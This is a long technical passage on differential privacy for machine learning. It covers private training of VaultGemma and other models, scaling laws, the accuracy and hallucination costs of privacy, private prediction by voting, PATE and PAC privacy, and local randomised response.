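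That result used a form of augmentation multiplicity, the most effective technique in the study. The engineer makes several altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and averages their gradients before clipping. The image still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. A simpler version of the technique raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8, but only from 32.2% to 32.4% at ε = 0.1. Each pass with augmentation multiplicity took 94 times as long as training without DP, compared with 8.5 times as long for ordinary DP-SGD.

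Many published gains are too small to trust because the noise makes results vary between runs. In 500 private training runs from scratch at ε = 4, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%, although only the random seed differed. A researcher who tries ten seeds and reports the best three can make a useless method look good. Choosing seeds this way also voids the privacy guarantee, since the proof assumes that nobody has selected the noise.

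### VaultGemma

Private training is harder for text than for images because a language model has to learn many separate facts, some of which appear only a few times in the training data. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with DP. It used the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that it had used for Gemma 2, an earlier model. *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

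| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E: easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA: questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's 39.1% on HellaSwag is quite weak, since random guessing would score 25%. It did worst on TriviaQA, where it gave less than a third as many correct answers as Gemma 3. Gemma 3 had a newer design and training recipe, so DP didn't cause the whole gap. Google describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, which seems fair for ARC-E but generous for HellaSwag.

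VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google ran 100,000 updates with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, or about four passes through the data. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the noise vector in each averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04. The signal could have a length of at most 1, but it was much shorter in practice because the gradients of half a million different texts partly cancel, so the noise could still slow learning.

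The engineers also tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They took about a million samples, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some passages. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when the engineers accepted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, though this test would miss subtler leaks.

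The main weakness is the privacy unit, a single training sequence, because one person's information can appear in many sequences. According to the report on the model, the training mix could contain the same document up to seven times, and long documents ran across several sequences. Privacy losses add up, as they did over the dialysis patient's visits, so for a one-sequence document that appeared seven times, an ε of 2 becomes 14. Someone whose phone number is on 100 web pages has no useful guarantee. Google filtered out some personal information before training, but that filtering has no formal privacy guarantee.

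VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's private training library, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is VaultGemma. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) also used VaultGemma to show that DP works at production scale.

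### Smaller models and larger batches

Google used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs to predict the results of large ones, to help choose VaultGemma's model size and batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived these laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio. This ratio is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, which equals σ divided by the batch size if the clipping limit is 1.

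A privacy accountant can calculate the σ needed for any combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of updates. McKenna and colleagues could therefore predict the loss for settings they had not run. The method assumes that ε and the batch size affect the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio. For VaultGemma, a refined version predicted the final loss to within 1%.

The computation needed for training is roughly

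6 × parameters × training tokens,

so with a fixed budget, an engineer can afford larger batches only by shrinking the model or making fewer updates. Under DP it pays to shrink the model, because extra parameters lengthen the noise vector but not the clipped signal. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best non-private one about 10 billion.

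Without DP, a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma processed about 53,000, counting repeats, so it needed over 2,000 times as much computation as a model of its size would under the rule of 20. The real difference is smaller, because companies now often train small models for much longer than the rule suggests. According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma, the noise also makes training less stable and sudden jumps in the loss more likely.

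Even at ε = 1,000, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without DP. Engineers who copy a non-private design therefore waste a lot of computation. In one comparison with data from 10 million people, the optimised design matched the best of three plausible alternatives using a fifth of the computation.

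Extra computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Further progress requires more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a company could train a billion-parameter model optimally with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma could be trained with ε = 2 partly because its 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences, each counted as a separate privacy unit. A company that wanted to protect people rather than sequences would have far fewer units.

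### Costs that the average hides

Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have a rare form of diabetes. If private training cuts the model's accuracy for these patients from 80% to 20%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which most researchers would consider a good result.

DP makes some of this loss unavoidable. If only five patients have the rare form and the model satisfies pure DP at ε = 0.1, the model is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely to recognise the rare form as it would be without those five patients' data. This limit follows from the definition of DP, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. Clipping, which probably distorts unusual patients' gradients most, can increase the loss. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that accuracy under DP-SGD falls most for under-represented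 groups.

Rare facts pose the same problem as rare patients. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues studied what a private model writes about things it has failed to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were newer than the model's original training data. They gave the model each title, had it write the article, and measured the share of its claims that the real article supported.

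| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning without DP improved the AI articles by about five points, but this gain disappeared at ε = 8. The differences are modest, and for AI articles at ε = 16 they are not statistically significant in every test. Human readers saw a larger gap. In articles that had scored at least 50% for both models, they found support in the source for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's claims.

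Many studies judge private language models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. On the science articles, the private model often had better perplexity than the non-private one but still made more false claims, which those studies would have missed. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words. This may be harmless when several words would fit, but usually only one date or drug name is correct.

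VaultGemma did worse than the non-private Gemma models in all three tests. On the science articles, the source supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but was trained on the same data. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before the articles existed, scored 39.1%. The articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data, but that seems to have helped it very little.

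Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts about fictional places to find out how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. Without DP, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. These thresholds would change with a larger dataset and larger batches, but a hospital that privately fine-tunes a model on its own treatment guidelines still should not expect it to learn a dose that appears in only one document.

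### Private fine-tuning and public pretraining

Fine-tuning works better when the model mainly has to learn a style or a set of habits from the private data. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) adapted a 4-billion-parameter code-completion model to the internal code of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. They froze the original parameters and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. This leaves far fewer parameters to train, so the noise vector is much shorter.

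On ChrF++, which measures the overlap between suggested and real code, the score rose from 69.3 to 75.3 without DP and to 74.8 with it. Private training kept about 90% of the improvement on this measure and 70% to 75% on two others. Grigorenko and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack and scored it by its AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random outside one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The attack scored 0.90 against the non-private model and 0.61 against the private one.

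The private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the non-private one on 8 million, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of DP on accuracy or leakage. The formal guarantee is also weak at ε ≈ 30, so the evidence for privacy is that the attack failed.

Another objection to this approach is that DP protects only the fine-tuning data. The original model may have memorised personal details during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, especially when anyone can download the weights and search them for personal data. Much of the text on the internet was posted without the consent of the people it describes, and data is often called "public" only because a company was able to collect it.

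I think of two different promises that a hospital might make about such a model.

 

The hospital can promise its patients that fine-tuning reveals little about their records, but it cannot extend that promise to anyone whose data were also used in pretraining. Overlap between the two datasets also makes private fine-tuning look more accurate than it is. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J for this reason, since its pretraining data are open to inspection and contain nothing written after 2020.

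### How little noise is possible

Better engineering has reduced the cost of noise, but Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit in January 2026. Suppose DP-SGD makes one pass through shuffled data in M updates. Then either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or a worst-case attacker gains a substantial advantage. At M = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.23. It falls very slowly as M grows, and for 23 million updates it is still 0.17.

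The proof uses an attacker who knows every gradient except the target's and subtracts them from each noisy sum. This leaves M numbers, which are pure noise except that the target's gradient shifts one of them by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M draws of Gaussian noise is usually a little below √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so a shift greater than this tends to stand out.

The attacker therefore guesses that the target was in the data if any number on the list exceeds 1/σ. If σ is at or below the threshold and M = 10,000, this attack detects at least half of members and wrongly flags at most about 9% of non-members. If the target is equally likely to be in or out of the data, the attack is right at least 73% of the time, apart from a negligible correction. Pure DP at ε = 1 would allow at most the same 73%. Under Poisson sampling the threshold is the same, but the guaranteed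 advantage is about a third smaller, because a record has roughly a 37% chance of being missing from a given pass.

Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with σ set at the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy after ten passes fell from 80.1% to 40.4%. With batches of 512, it fell from 70.5% to 59.8%, although σ was slightly higher. They had chosen most of the training settings for runs without noise, so these figures probably exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The difference between the batch sizes fits the scaling laws, in which accuracy depends on σ divided by the batch size.

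The limit does not constrain VaultGemma. One pass through its data takes about 24,500 updates, which gives a threshold of 0.22, and Google used a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.614, nearly three times that. Training can tolerate a larger σ because each batch contains half a million sequences. The JetBrains model made about 156 updates with σ = 0.275, below the threshold of 0.31 for that number of updates, so its large ε reflects a real weakness against a worst-case attacker.

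In practice, a single-digit ε usually requires more noise than this limit does. Noise at the threshold gives an ε of at least 19.5 after only one pass through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The hospital, with 10,000 patients and batches of 500, has a threshold of 0.41 but would need a σ of roughly 2.3 to achieve ε = 2 over 20 passes. In a logistic regression with 20 weights, the resulting noise vector has a length of about 0.02, which is easy to tolerate. In a network with a million parameters, its length is nearly 5, several times the maximum length of the signal.

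## Adding noise to predictions under a formal guarantee

If the hospital only wants to answer queries, the model's weights don't have to be safe to publish. The hospital can train the diabetes model without noise, keep the weights on its own server and add noise to each answer. Dwork and Feldman (2018) formally defined this approach, called private prediction, in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*. An answer contains far fewer numbers than a set of weights, and one patient's record usually changes an answer much less than it changes the weights, so less noise might be enough.

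The definition requires the whole series of queries and answers to satisfy (ε, δ)-DP, even when users choose each query based on earlier answers. The hospital therefore sets a budget of B answers in advance. All users share this budget, since they could pool what they learn. If doctors send 50 queries a day, a budget of 100 lasts two days, after which the hospital has to stop answering, accept a larger ε or train a new model on new patients. Private training has no such limit, because answers from private weights are only post-processing.

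### Noise on the scores

A linear model computes a score from a patient's data and converts it into a probability. In the hospital's logistic regression, replacing one patient moves the weights by at most 0.02. The inputs have a length of at most 1, so the score also moves by at most 0.02, and Laplace noise with a scale of 0.02 makes one answer private at ε = 1. For B answers under simple composition, the scale is 0.02B. van der Maaten gives the general version for several classes, which adds a random vector b to the scores with a density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where

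β = nΛε/(2KB).

With a budget of 100 answers, the hospital's noise has a scale of 2, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 88% or 12%. Output perturbation adds noise to the weights once and changes a typical score by only about 0.09, however many queries follow. For this model, output perturbation is more accurate when the budget is four or more answers.

Neural networks have no comparable formula, because nobody knows how far one record can move their scores or their weights. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one record can change it by at most 1. The hospital could scale the noise to that limit, but that much noise would obscure the prediction.

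Dwork and Feldman reduce the sensitivity by averaging. Suppose the hospital trains 100 networks on separate groups of 100 patients and averages their predicted probabilities. Replacing one patient affects only one network, so the average moves by at most 0.01, however much that network's prediction changes. One answer at ε = 1 then needs noise of only about one percentage point. Under simple composition, each of a hundred answers needs 100 times as much noise, which again obscures the predictions.

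### Voting among separate models

Averaging suits probabilities. If users need only a label, the models can vote. This method, called subsample-and-aggregate, has four steps:

1. Divide the training records into T separate parts.
2. Train an ordinary model on each part.
3. For each query, count the models' votes for each label.
4. Choose the answer at random, giving each label a probability proportional to exp(β × its votes).

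Every label is equally likely when β is 0, and the majority label almost always wins when β is large. The method works with any type of model, including decision trees, because the privacy proof depends only on the fact that one patient can change one vote.

It also makes it easy to protect people rather than records. If the hospital puts all 150 visits of its dialysis patient into the same part, they still affect only one vote, so the guarantee covers the patient with no extra noise. However, each model learns from little data. If the hospital trained 256 models, each would have about 39 patients.

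Suppose 256 models choose between 10 labels, and all of them vote for the right one. The probability of returning that label is

e^(256β) / (e^(256β) + 9).

van der Maaten sets β = ε/B. At ε = 1 and B = 100, β is 0.01 and the probability is 12.9/21.9, or about 59%. Even when every model is right, the service gives a wrong answer about two times in five. With a budget of 10 answers, it is almost always right.

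The published setting also adds too little noise for the claimed guarantee. If replacing one patient switches one of the 256 unanimous votes from label A to label B, the probability of answering B rises from 4.559% to 4.630%. This is a factor of e^0.0154, although β = 0.01 should limit it to e^0.01. If the same replacement switches a vote in this way on all 100 queries, the true ε is at least 1.54. The proof compares a label's exponential weights before and after the switch but omits the totals that turn these weights into probabilities. A switched vote multiplies B's weight by e^β and can also shrink the total by a factor of nearly e^β, so the privacy loss per answer can approach 2β.

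The safe setting is therefore β = ε/(2B), which agrees with Dwork and Feldman's proof for two labels. At B = 100, it lowers the chance that a unanimous vote gives the right answer to 29%. The table compares both settings with another form of voting, which adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count.

| Budget B | β = ε/B, as published | β = ε/(2B), corrected | Gaussian noise on the counts, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
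|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 59% | 29% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 11% | 52% |

All the figures are for a unanimous vote at ε = 1. Gaussian noise does much better because its privacy losses grow with the square root of the number of answers. Switching one vote changes two counts by 1 each, a distance of √2, so 100 answers need noise with a standard deviation of about 53 votes. That noise is very unlikely to overturn a unanimous lead of 256 votes, but it would often overturn a lead of 20. Models trained on 39 patients each will often disagree, which shrinks the lead.

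### Voting compared with private training

van der Maaten tested these methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear models and 256 voters. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was more accurate than private training for small budgets, until objective perturbation overtook it at about 80 answers. The corrected β would halve that to about 40, since each answer would use twice as much of the budget. At δ = 10⁻⁵, objective perturbation and DP-SGD were at least as accurate as voting at every budget tested. Noise on the scores did badly throughout.

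Voting did comparatively well with small training sets, apparently because averaging over many models prevents overfitting. Private training benefited more than voting as the training set grew towards a million digits, although the number of voters stayed at 256.

On CIFAR-10, van der Maaten compared DP-SGD with a vote among 16 neural networks. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting at about five answers. Voting did better when few answers were needed and ε was large. Both methods were far less accurate than a non-private network of the same design, which reached 86.6%. Even at ε = 5, the best private result was at least 30% lower. DP-SGD has improved a good deal since 2020, as the previous section shows.

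These experiments put voting at somewhat of a disadvantage. DP-SGD had an efficient privacy accountant, while voting relied on general composition rules, and van der Maaten suspects that this was the main reason for voting's poor results. By the arithmetic in the table, Gaussian noise on the counts would have allowed far more answers. The overall conclusion still seems right for services that answer many queries. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, repeated the comparison with exact Gaussian accounting on six tabular, image and text datasets. They used the best number of models for voting and did not count the privacy loss from choosing it. Voting's accuracy still fell to the level of random guessing on all six datasets as the number of answers grew.

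### Training a student on noisy votes

One way to keep users' queries from using up the privacy budget is to use it to label training data instead. PATE, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes this approach and calls the voting models teachers. The hospital would collect public records without diagnoses, perhaps from a health survey, ask the teachers to vote on each one, and add noise to the vote counts. It would then train a new model, called the student, on the public records and their noisy labels.

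The student learns about the private records only through those labels, so everything it does is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget. B is the number of labels on which the hospital used that budget. The guarantee does not cover the people in the public records, and the method works only if those people resemble the hospital's patients.

A refinement in 2018 reduced the privacy loss per label. If 250 of 256 teachers agree, switching one vote has almost no effect on the result, so the actual privacy loss is much smaller than the worst case. The refined version counts only this smaller loss and skips records on which the vote is not decisive.

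The total privacy loss now depends on the votes, and therefore on the private data. If the hospital publishes the resulting ε, or stops when its privacy budget runs out, it reveals something about its patients. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, point out that PATE with this accounting does not satisfy Dwork and Feldman's definition. This accounting also makes it hard to promise users a fixed number of answers. Assuming the worst-case privacy loss for every label avoids both problems, but allows fewer labels within the same budget.

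### Unlimited answers in theory

Theoretical results favor private prediction more than the experiments do. Suppose a patient has diabetes exactly when her blood sugar exceeds some unknown cutoff. This is about the simplest rule a model could learn, but Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, cites proofs that if blood sugar can take any real value, no DP training procedure can reliably learn the cutoff from a finite number of records.

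Answering one query privately is much easier. Dwork and Feldman's algorithm sorts the patients by blood sugar and starts with a 50% probability of answering "diabetes". It works upwards from the lowest reading to the query's reading, multiplying the probability by roughly e^ε for each patient with diabetes and dividing it by a similar factor for each patient without. After every step it keeps the probability between α and 1 − α, where α is a small error allowance. One record therefore has only a limited effect on the answer.

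The algorithm needs 12 ln(2/α)/(αε) records, no matter how finely the laboratory measures blood sugar. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, that is about 1,800 patients. If a perfect cutoff exists, the expected error is at most about 8%.

That covers one answer, and with standard methods the number of answers can grow at most with the square of the number of training records. Naor and colleagues removed this limit in 2023 with a method called everlasting prediction, which Stemmer describes. The system divides its records into parts, trains a model on each and answers queries by a noisy majority vote. Nearly all the models agree on most queries, so answering them causes little privacy loss. Once the system has answered more queries than it had training records, it uses the queries and their noisy labels as a new training set and starts again. It no longer uses the original patients' records, so those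 patients' privacy loss stops growing.

In everlasting prediction, queries become training data, so later answers could reveal them. The guarantee therefore covers queries as well as training records, but it protects a query only from other users, not from the hospital.

The method needs roughly d²/(αε²) records, where d is the VC dimension of the candidate rules, a measure of their complexity, and α is the permitted error rate. For a linear model with 20 inputs, d is 21, so an error rate of 5% at ε = 1 requires 8,820 records before counting constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors could easily push the requirement beyond the hospital's 10,000 patients. Errors in the noisy labels also build up from one round to the next, and controlling them generally takes an impractical amount of computation.

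Everlasting prediction also assumes that queries come from the same population as the original patients, and a few that don't can spoil the next training set for everyone. Stemmer shows how to tolerate such queries, but the method needs roughly 1/(αγ) times as many records if only a fraction γ of queries come from that population. With α = 5% and γ = 50%, that means about 40 times as many. Stemmer's more efficient version works for rules that set a range for each measurement, such as an age between 40 and 70 and a body mass index above 30.

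### Private next-token prediction

Language models use up a privacy budget faster because they write one token at a time and each token is a separate release. A single reply can use as much of the budget as hundreds of answers. An earlier method mixed the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over all tokens, but according to Flemings and colleagues, it needed an ε of about 60 to be practical.

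Their own method, PMixED, uses a public language model to limit what each token reveals. The hospital divides its private texts into separate parts and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each. For every token, the service then does the following:

1. Pick a random subset of the fine-tuned models.
2. Mix each chosen model's prediction with the public one, as λ × private + (1 − λ) × public, using the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public prediction.
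3. Average the mixtures and draw the next token from the result.

The distance is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Changing one text affects only one fine-tuned model, and that model's mixture stays close to the public prediction both before and after the change. Language models already choose tokens at random, so PMixED needs no added noise. Its guarantee covers changing all the texts in one part, not just a single text.

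Flemings and colleagues report that PMixED outperformed DP-SGD on two large datasets at ε = 8. But the total budget must cover every token, so the permitted distance shrinks as the service produces more text. Eventually λ approaches zero, and users get little more than the public model's predictions.

### PAC privacy

All these methods add enough noise for the worst case, even when a model's answers hardly ever depend on one record. Calculating exactly how much one record can change the output is computationally intractable in general. Zhu and colleagues instead measure how much answers vary across models trained on random subsets of the data, using the probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy framework.

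The hospital would create 128 overlapping subsets of its records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset. It would then choose one subset at random and keep that choice secret. For each query:

1. All 128 models predict a label.
2. The service measures how much the predictions differ and sets the noise accordingly.
3. It adds this noise to the secret model's prediction and returns the label with the highest value.
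4. It calculates what an attacker could now infer about the secret choice, and uses this when setting the noise for the next query.

Step 4 is the main new idea. An attacker learns from each answer, so noise that was sufficient at the start may not be enough later. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with this adjustment, the total leakage after T answers is at most bT, even if the attacker chooses every query. Here b is the permitted mutual information per answer, which measures how much an answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty on average. Each record has a 50% chance of being in the secret subset, and an attacker's probability p of guessing correctly whether it is there satisfies

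p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ bT.

With b = 2⁻³² and a million answers, bT is about 0.00023 and p is at most 51.08%. The table shows accuracy at this setting on four of the six datasets.

| Dataset | All records, no privacy | Random half, no noise | b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
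| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Census (income above $50,000) | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |

The accuracy of 87.79% on CIFAR-10 is impressive for a million answers, and it barely depends on b, rising by only 0.1 points at b = 2⁻¹⁶. The noise formula explains why. If a share π of the models answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the noise is initially π(1 − π)/b. When all the models agree, the variance is zero and the answer is exact. When a single model out of 128 disagrees, the standard deviation at b = 2⁻³² is about 5,800, while "yes" and "no" are only about 1 apart. The answer is then in effect a coin toss, even though 127 models agree. Reducing b further cannot make it more random, so accuracy stays the same.

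The hospital's model would be reliable for clear cases but useless for borderline ones, where a doctor most needs help.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked their system with the best possible rule for inferring membership from the answers. At b = 2⁻³², the attack did no better than chance after a million queries. At a much looser b of 2⁻¹², it was right 90% of the time after 200,000 queries and always right after 600,000. The queries were random training images, so better-chosen queries might reveal more, up to the limit set by the bound.

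### Why the PAC bound is not a DP guarantee

Zhu and colleagues describe a 51.08% bound on membership inference as matching DP with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. DP with these parameters gives the same bound but guarantees considerably more, as they acknowledge.

The PAC bound is an average over the random choice of subset, while DP must hold for every possible dataset. The average can therefore hide rare but severe leaks. The budget of 0.00023 would also permit a system that revealed the entire secret subset in about one run in 21,000 and nothing in the others.

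A more serious difference concerns the pool of records from which the hospital draws its subsets. Suppose all 128 models answer "no" to some query, so the service always answers "no". Suppose also that replacing one patient's record in the pool changes the answer of just one model, and that the service then answers "yes" at random about half the time. That one record has raised the probability of a "yes" from zero to about 0.5, so DP fails for every ε unless δ is about 0.5. An attacker who knew the rest of the pool could tell the two versions of the record apart after a few queries. The PAC theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes the attacker already knows the whole pool and protects only the choice of which half the hospital used. Its guarantee is therefore unsuitable when the fact that someone is a patient, or the contents of her record, must be kept secret.

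It is therefore misleading to compare the 87.8% directly with the 72.5% that private training from scratch achieves on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Private training from scratch gives a stronger guarantee and places no limit on the number of answers.

Zhu and colleagues can remove the limit on answers by training a student, as PATE does. Their system labelled 210,000 public images from ImageNet, but only 59% of the labels were right because these images differ from CIFAR-10's. A statistical filter then kept the 40% of images whose labels stood out clearly from the noise, and over 95% of those labels were right. The student reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, more than the system that labelled its training images, with membership inference held to 50.49%. But private fine-tuning of a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 97.8% at ε = 1. DP therefore gives higher accuracy and a stronger guarantee where labelled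 public images are available, though the student has the advantage of needing no public labels.

### PAC privacy for generated text

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to language models in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (September 2026). They fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 on overlapping halves of a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, the original public model proposes 200 candidates, each fine-tuned version votes for one, and the service adds noise to the secret version's vote. The chosen token then becomes part of the next query.

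Language models usually pick tokens at random, which would make the versions disagree even if their predictions were identical. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore give all 128 versions the same random numbers, so similar predictions usually lead to the same token. When each version votes for its most likely candidate, all 128 agree on about 83% of tokens, and those tokens need no noise.

In that mode, the public model predicted 38.2% of tokens correctly and a non-private model fine-tuned on all the articles predicted 43.9%. The private system reached 42.4% at b = 2⁻³², or 74% of the non-private model's improvement over the public model. The bound on membership inference is again 51.08%, but after a million tokens (only 2,000 replies of 500 tokens) rather than a million queries. Measured leakage was about 17% of the amount counted in the privacy accounting, probably because the accounting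 adds the full b even for tokens on which every version agrees. Running all 128 versions together took five times as long per token as running one model.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared the system with PMixED, adjusting both to the same bound on membership inference. Their PAC system kept 98% of the improvement it would have had without noise, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens. The comparison gives the PAC system an advantage, because PMixED also has to satisfy DP.

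The most worrying result is that the service can still reveal memorised text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret string in the collection and forced every version whose subset contained it to reproduce it. At one of the settings they tested, the service produced the string at essentially the same rate whether or not the secret version had memorised it, so an attacker could not tell which was the case. Half the versions vote for the string, so heavy noise can select it whichever version is the secret one. If the string were a patient's phone number, users would still see it. Under DP with a small ε and δ, the service could produce a number that appears in only one record hardly more often than if that record had never existed.

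## Randomising training records before they are collected

Every method so far needs someone to hold the raw records. Patients who don't trust the hospital with theirs can randomise them on their own phones and send only the noisy versions, which is local DP. Because post-processing preserves DP, the hospital can then train and publish any number of models on these versions with no further privacy loss. However, the error is much larger, as the diabetes count showed.

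### Randomised response

The oldest local method, randomised response, comes from survey research. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. In a common version, a patient who is asked whether she has diabetes secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

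A patient with diabetes therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and a patient without it with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one patient as from another, so the method satisfies pure local DP with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, as *RAPPOR* (2014) also calculates. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) describes Warner's survey as one in which respondents give the true answer with probability 2/3, which makes ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.7. For any chosen ε, the probability of a true answer should be e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

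The share of "yes" answers is biased, but the hospital can correct it. If a share p of patients has diabetes, the expected share of "yes" answers is

q = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2,

so the hospital estimates p as 2q − 1/2. If 30% answer "yes", the estimate is 10%. At that rate, a "yes" from one patient raises the probability that she has diabetes only from 10% to 25%.

Doubling q also doubles its random error. Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so with 10,000 patients the coin flips give q a standard error of 0.43 percentage points and the estimate one of 0.87. A trusted hospital could instead add Laplace noise to the true count. At the same ε, this noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 patients, or 0.013 percentage points. The local error is about 67 times as large, and the ratio grows with the number of people:

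| People | Local error (percentage points) | Central error (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.013 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.087 | 0.00013 | 673 |

The noise under central DP stays at 1.3 patients however many people take part, while under local DP each new patient adds noise, and the total grows with the square root of the number of patients. To match the error of central DP with 10,000 patients, the hospital would need randomised answers from about 45 million.

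Whether this noise matters depends on the question. If the 10,000 patients are a random sample from a country where 10% of people have diabetes, sampling alone causes a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. An extra 0.87 points from the local noise is undesirable but tolerable. For a disease that affects 20 of the 10,000, the local noise in the count is 87 patients, and the hospital could not tell whether any of them had the disease.

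### How many raw records a noisy one is worth

A better local method would not help much. In *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016) proved lower bounds on the error of any local method, including methods in which each question depends on earlier answers. For ε up to about 0.66, local DP reduces the effective sample size in a standard lower bound from n to at most 4ε²n.

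With randomised response, the number of people needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the square of 1/ε when ε is small. Suppose diabetes rates in two cities differ by 10 percentage points. For small ε, the shares of "yes" answers differ by only about ε/2 times as much, or half a percentage point at ε = 0.1. Detecting a difference 20 times smaller takes about 400 times as many people, so if about half the patients have diabetes, 10,000 randomised answers give about as much information as 25 truthful ones.

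The loss can be worse for quantities without a natural upper limit. If the hospital knows only that a measurement has a finite variance, the best possible squared error falls in proportion to 1/√(nε²), compared with 1/n for raw data. Halving the typical error then takes 16 times as many people instead of four.

Duchi and colleagues tested this on the 2010 salaries of University of California employees. The average salary was $39,531, but two people earned over $2 million. They capped high salaries, added Laplace noise to every salary, and estimated the mean from half of the 252,540 employees. At ε = 1 the typical error was $2,373, or 6%, compared with $82 without privacy. At ε = 0.1 it was $11,849. These results use the best of many possible caps, chosen after the fact, so a real survey would probably do worse. A trusted collector could achieve ε = 1 by capping salaries at $3 million, which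 would affect nobody, and adding about $34 of noise to the mean.

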